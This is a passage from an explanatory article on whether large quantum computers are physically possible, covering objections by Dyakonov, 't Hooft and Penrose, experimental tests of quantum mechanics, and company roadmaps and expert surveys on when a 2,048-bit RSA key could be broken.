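The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov made a different objection in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2018. A machine with 1,000 qubits has 2^1000, or about 10^300, amplitudes, which can all vary continuously. He thought nobody could ever control so many quantities.

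The usual reply is that engineers control the pulses, not each amplitude, and the number of pulses grows with the number of qubits and operations. A thousand coins also have 2^1000 possible outcomes, each with its own probability, but nobody has to adjust those probabilities one by one. The error-correction checks also turn small continuous errors into whole flips. If control became harder as the number of amplitudes grew, larger codes should do much worse. But on Helios, going from 13 to 73 physical qubits raised the number of amplitudes from 8,192 to about 10^22, and logical errors fell a hundredfold. Dyakonov could still be right that controlling a million qubits accurately is impractical, but the number of amplitudes wouldn't be the reason.

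A few physicists expect quantum mechanics to fail for large systems. Gerard 't Hooft, a Nobel laureate, thinks a classical process at the smallest possible scale may underlie quantum mechanics. A quantum computer could then do no more than a classical computer with parts of that size, but it could still break today's encryption keys. If such a classical computer had one part in every cube 1.6 × 10^-35 meters wide (the Planck length), and each part took a step every 5 × 10^-44 seconds, one liter of it would do more than 10^144 steps a second. Breaking a 2,048-bit key classically takes only about 2^112 steps, or 5 × 10^33.

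Roger Penrose has proposed that gravity destroys a quantum combination of states more quickly when more mass is in two places at once. The two states of an ion qubit are internal states of the same atom, so the mass is in nearly the same place in both, and the effect would probably be negligible even in a large computer.

Experiments so far agree with quantum mechanics. The calculation by Qiu and colleagues undermined IBM's claim to have beaten classical computers, but it is also useful evidence that the theory holds. They scored the quantum computer's samples against the theory's exact predictions, on a scale where random guesses average 0 and a perfect machine averages 1. The 64-qubit samples scored 0.39, about what would be expected from the machine's measured noise. This doesn't rule out a failure of quantum mechanics at a million qubits, but such a failure would be one of the most important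 discoveries in physics.

### Roadmaps and expert forecasts

Quantinuum plans to have a fault-tolerant quantum computer by 2029, according to Thailand Business News' *Quantinuum Breaks Error-Correction World Record by 10x*. In 2025 IBM announced plans for a 2029 machine with 200 logical qubits that could run 100 million operations, and a 2033 machine with 2,000 logical qubits that could run a billion. The 2033 machine would come close to breaking a 2,048-bit key, which would take about 2,400 logical qubits and just under a billion Toffoli gates with one of the circuits in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*.

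Developers have a mixed record of meeting their targets. IBM promised chips with 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits for 2021, 2022 and 2023 and delivered all three on time. But more qubits didn't make the machines much more useful, and IBM went back to smaller chips with fewer errors. Goals that depended on qubit quality took longer. The 2004 roadmap projected 50 physical qubits by 2012, which was seven years too early, judging by Google's 53-qubit chip of 2019. In 2018 Google announced Bristlecone, a 72-qubit chip that people expected to run the surface code, according to *Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold* (2022). Google got below the surface code's error threshold six years later, on other chips.

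In a 2024 survey for the Global Risk Institute in Canada, Michele Mosca and Marco Piani asked 32 experts how likely it was that, within ten years, a quantum computer would be able to break a 2,048-bit RSA key in a day. The average answer was between 19% and 34%. The experts chose from broad bands of probability, and the two figures are averages of the bottom and the top of those bands. The sample was small, and many of the experts work on quantum computers, so they know the problems well but may be more hopeful than outsiders. They answered before Gidney's million-qubit estimate and the Helios results, both of which would probably have raised their estimates.
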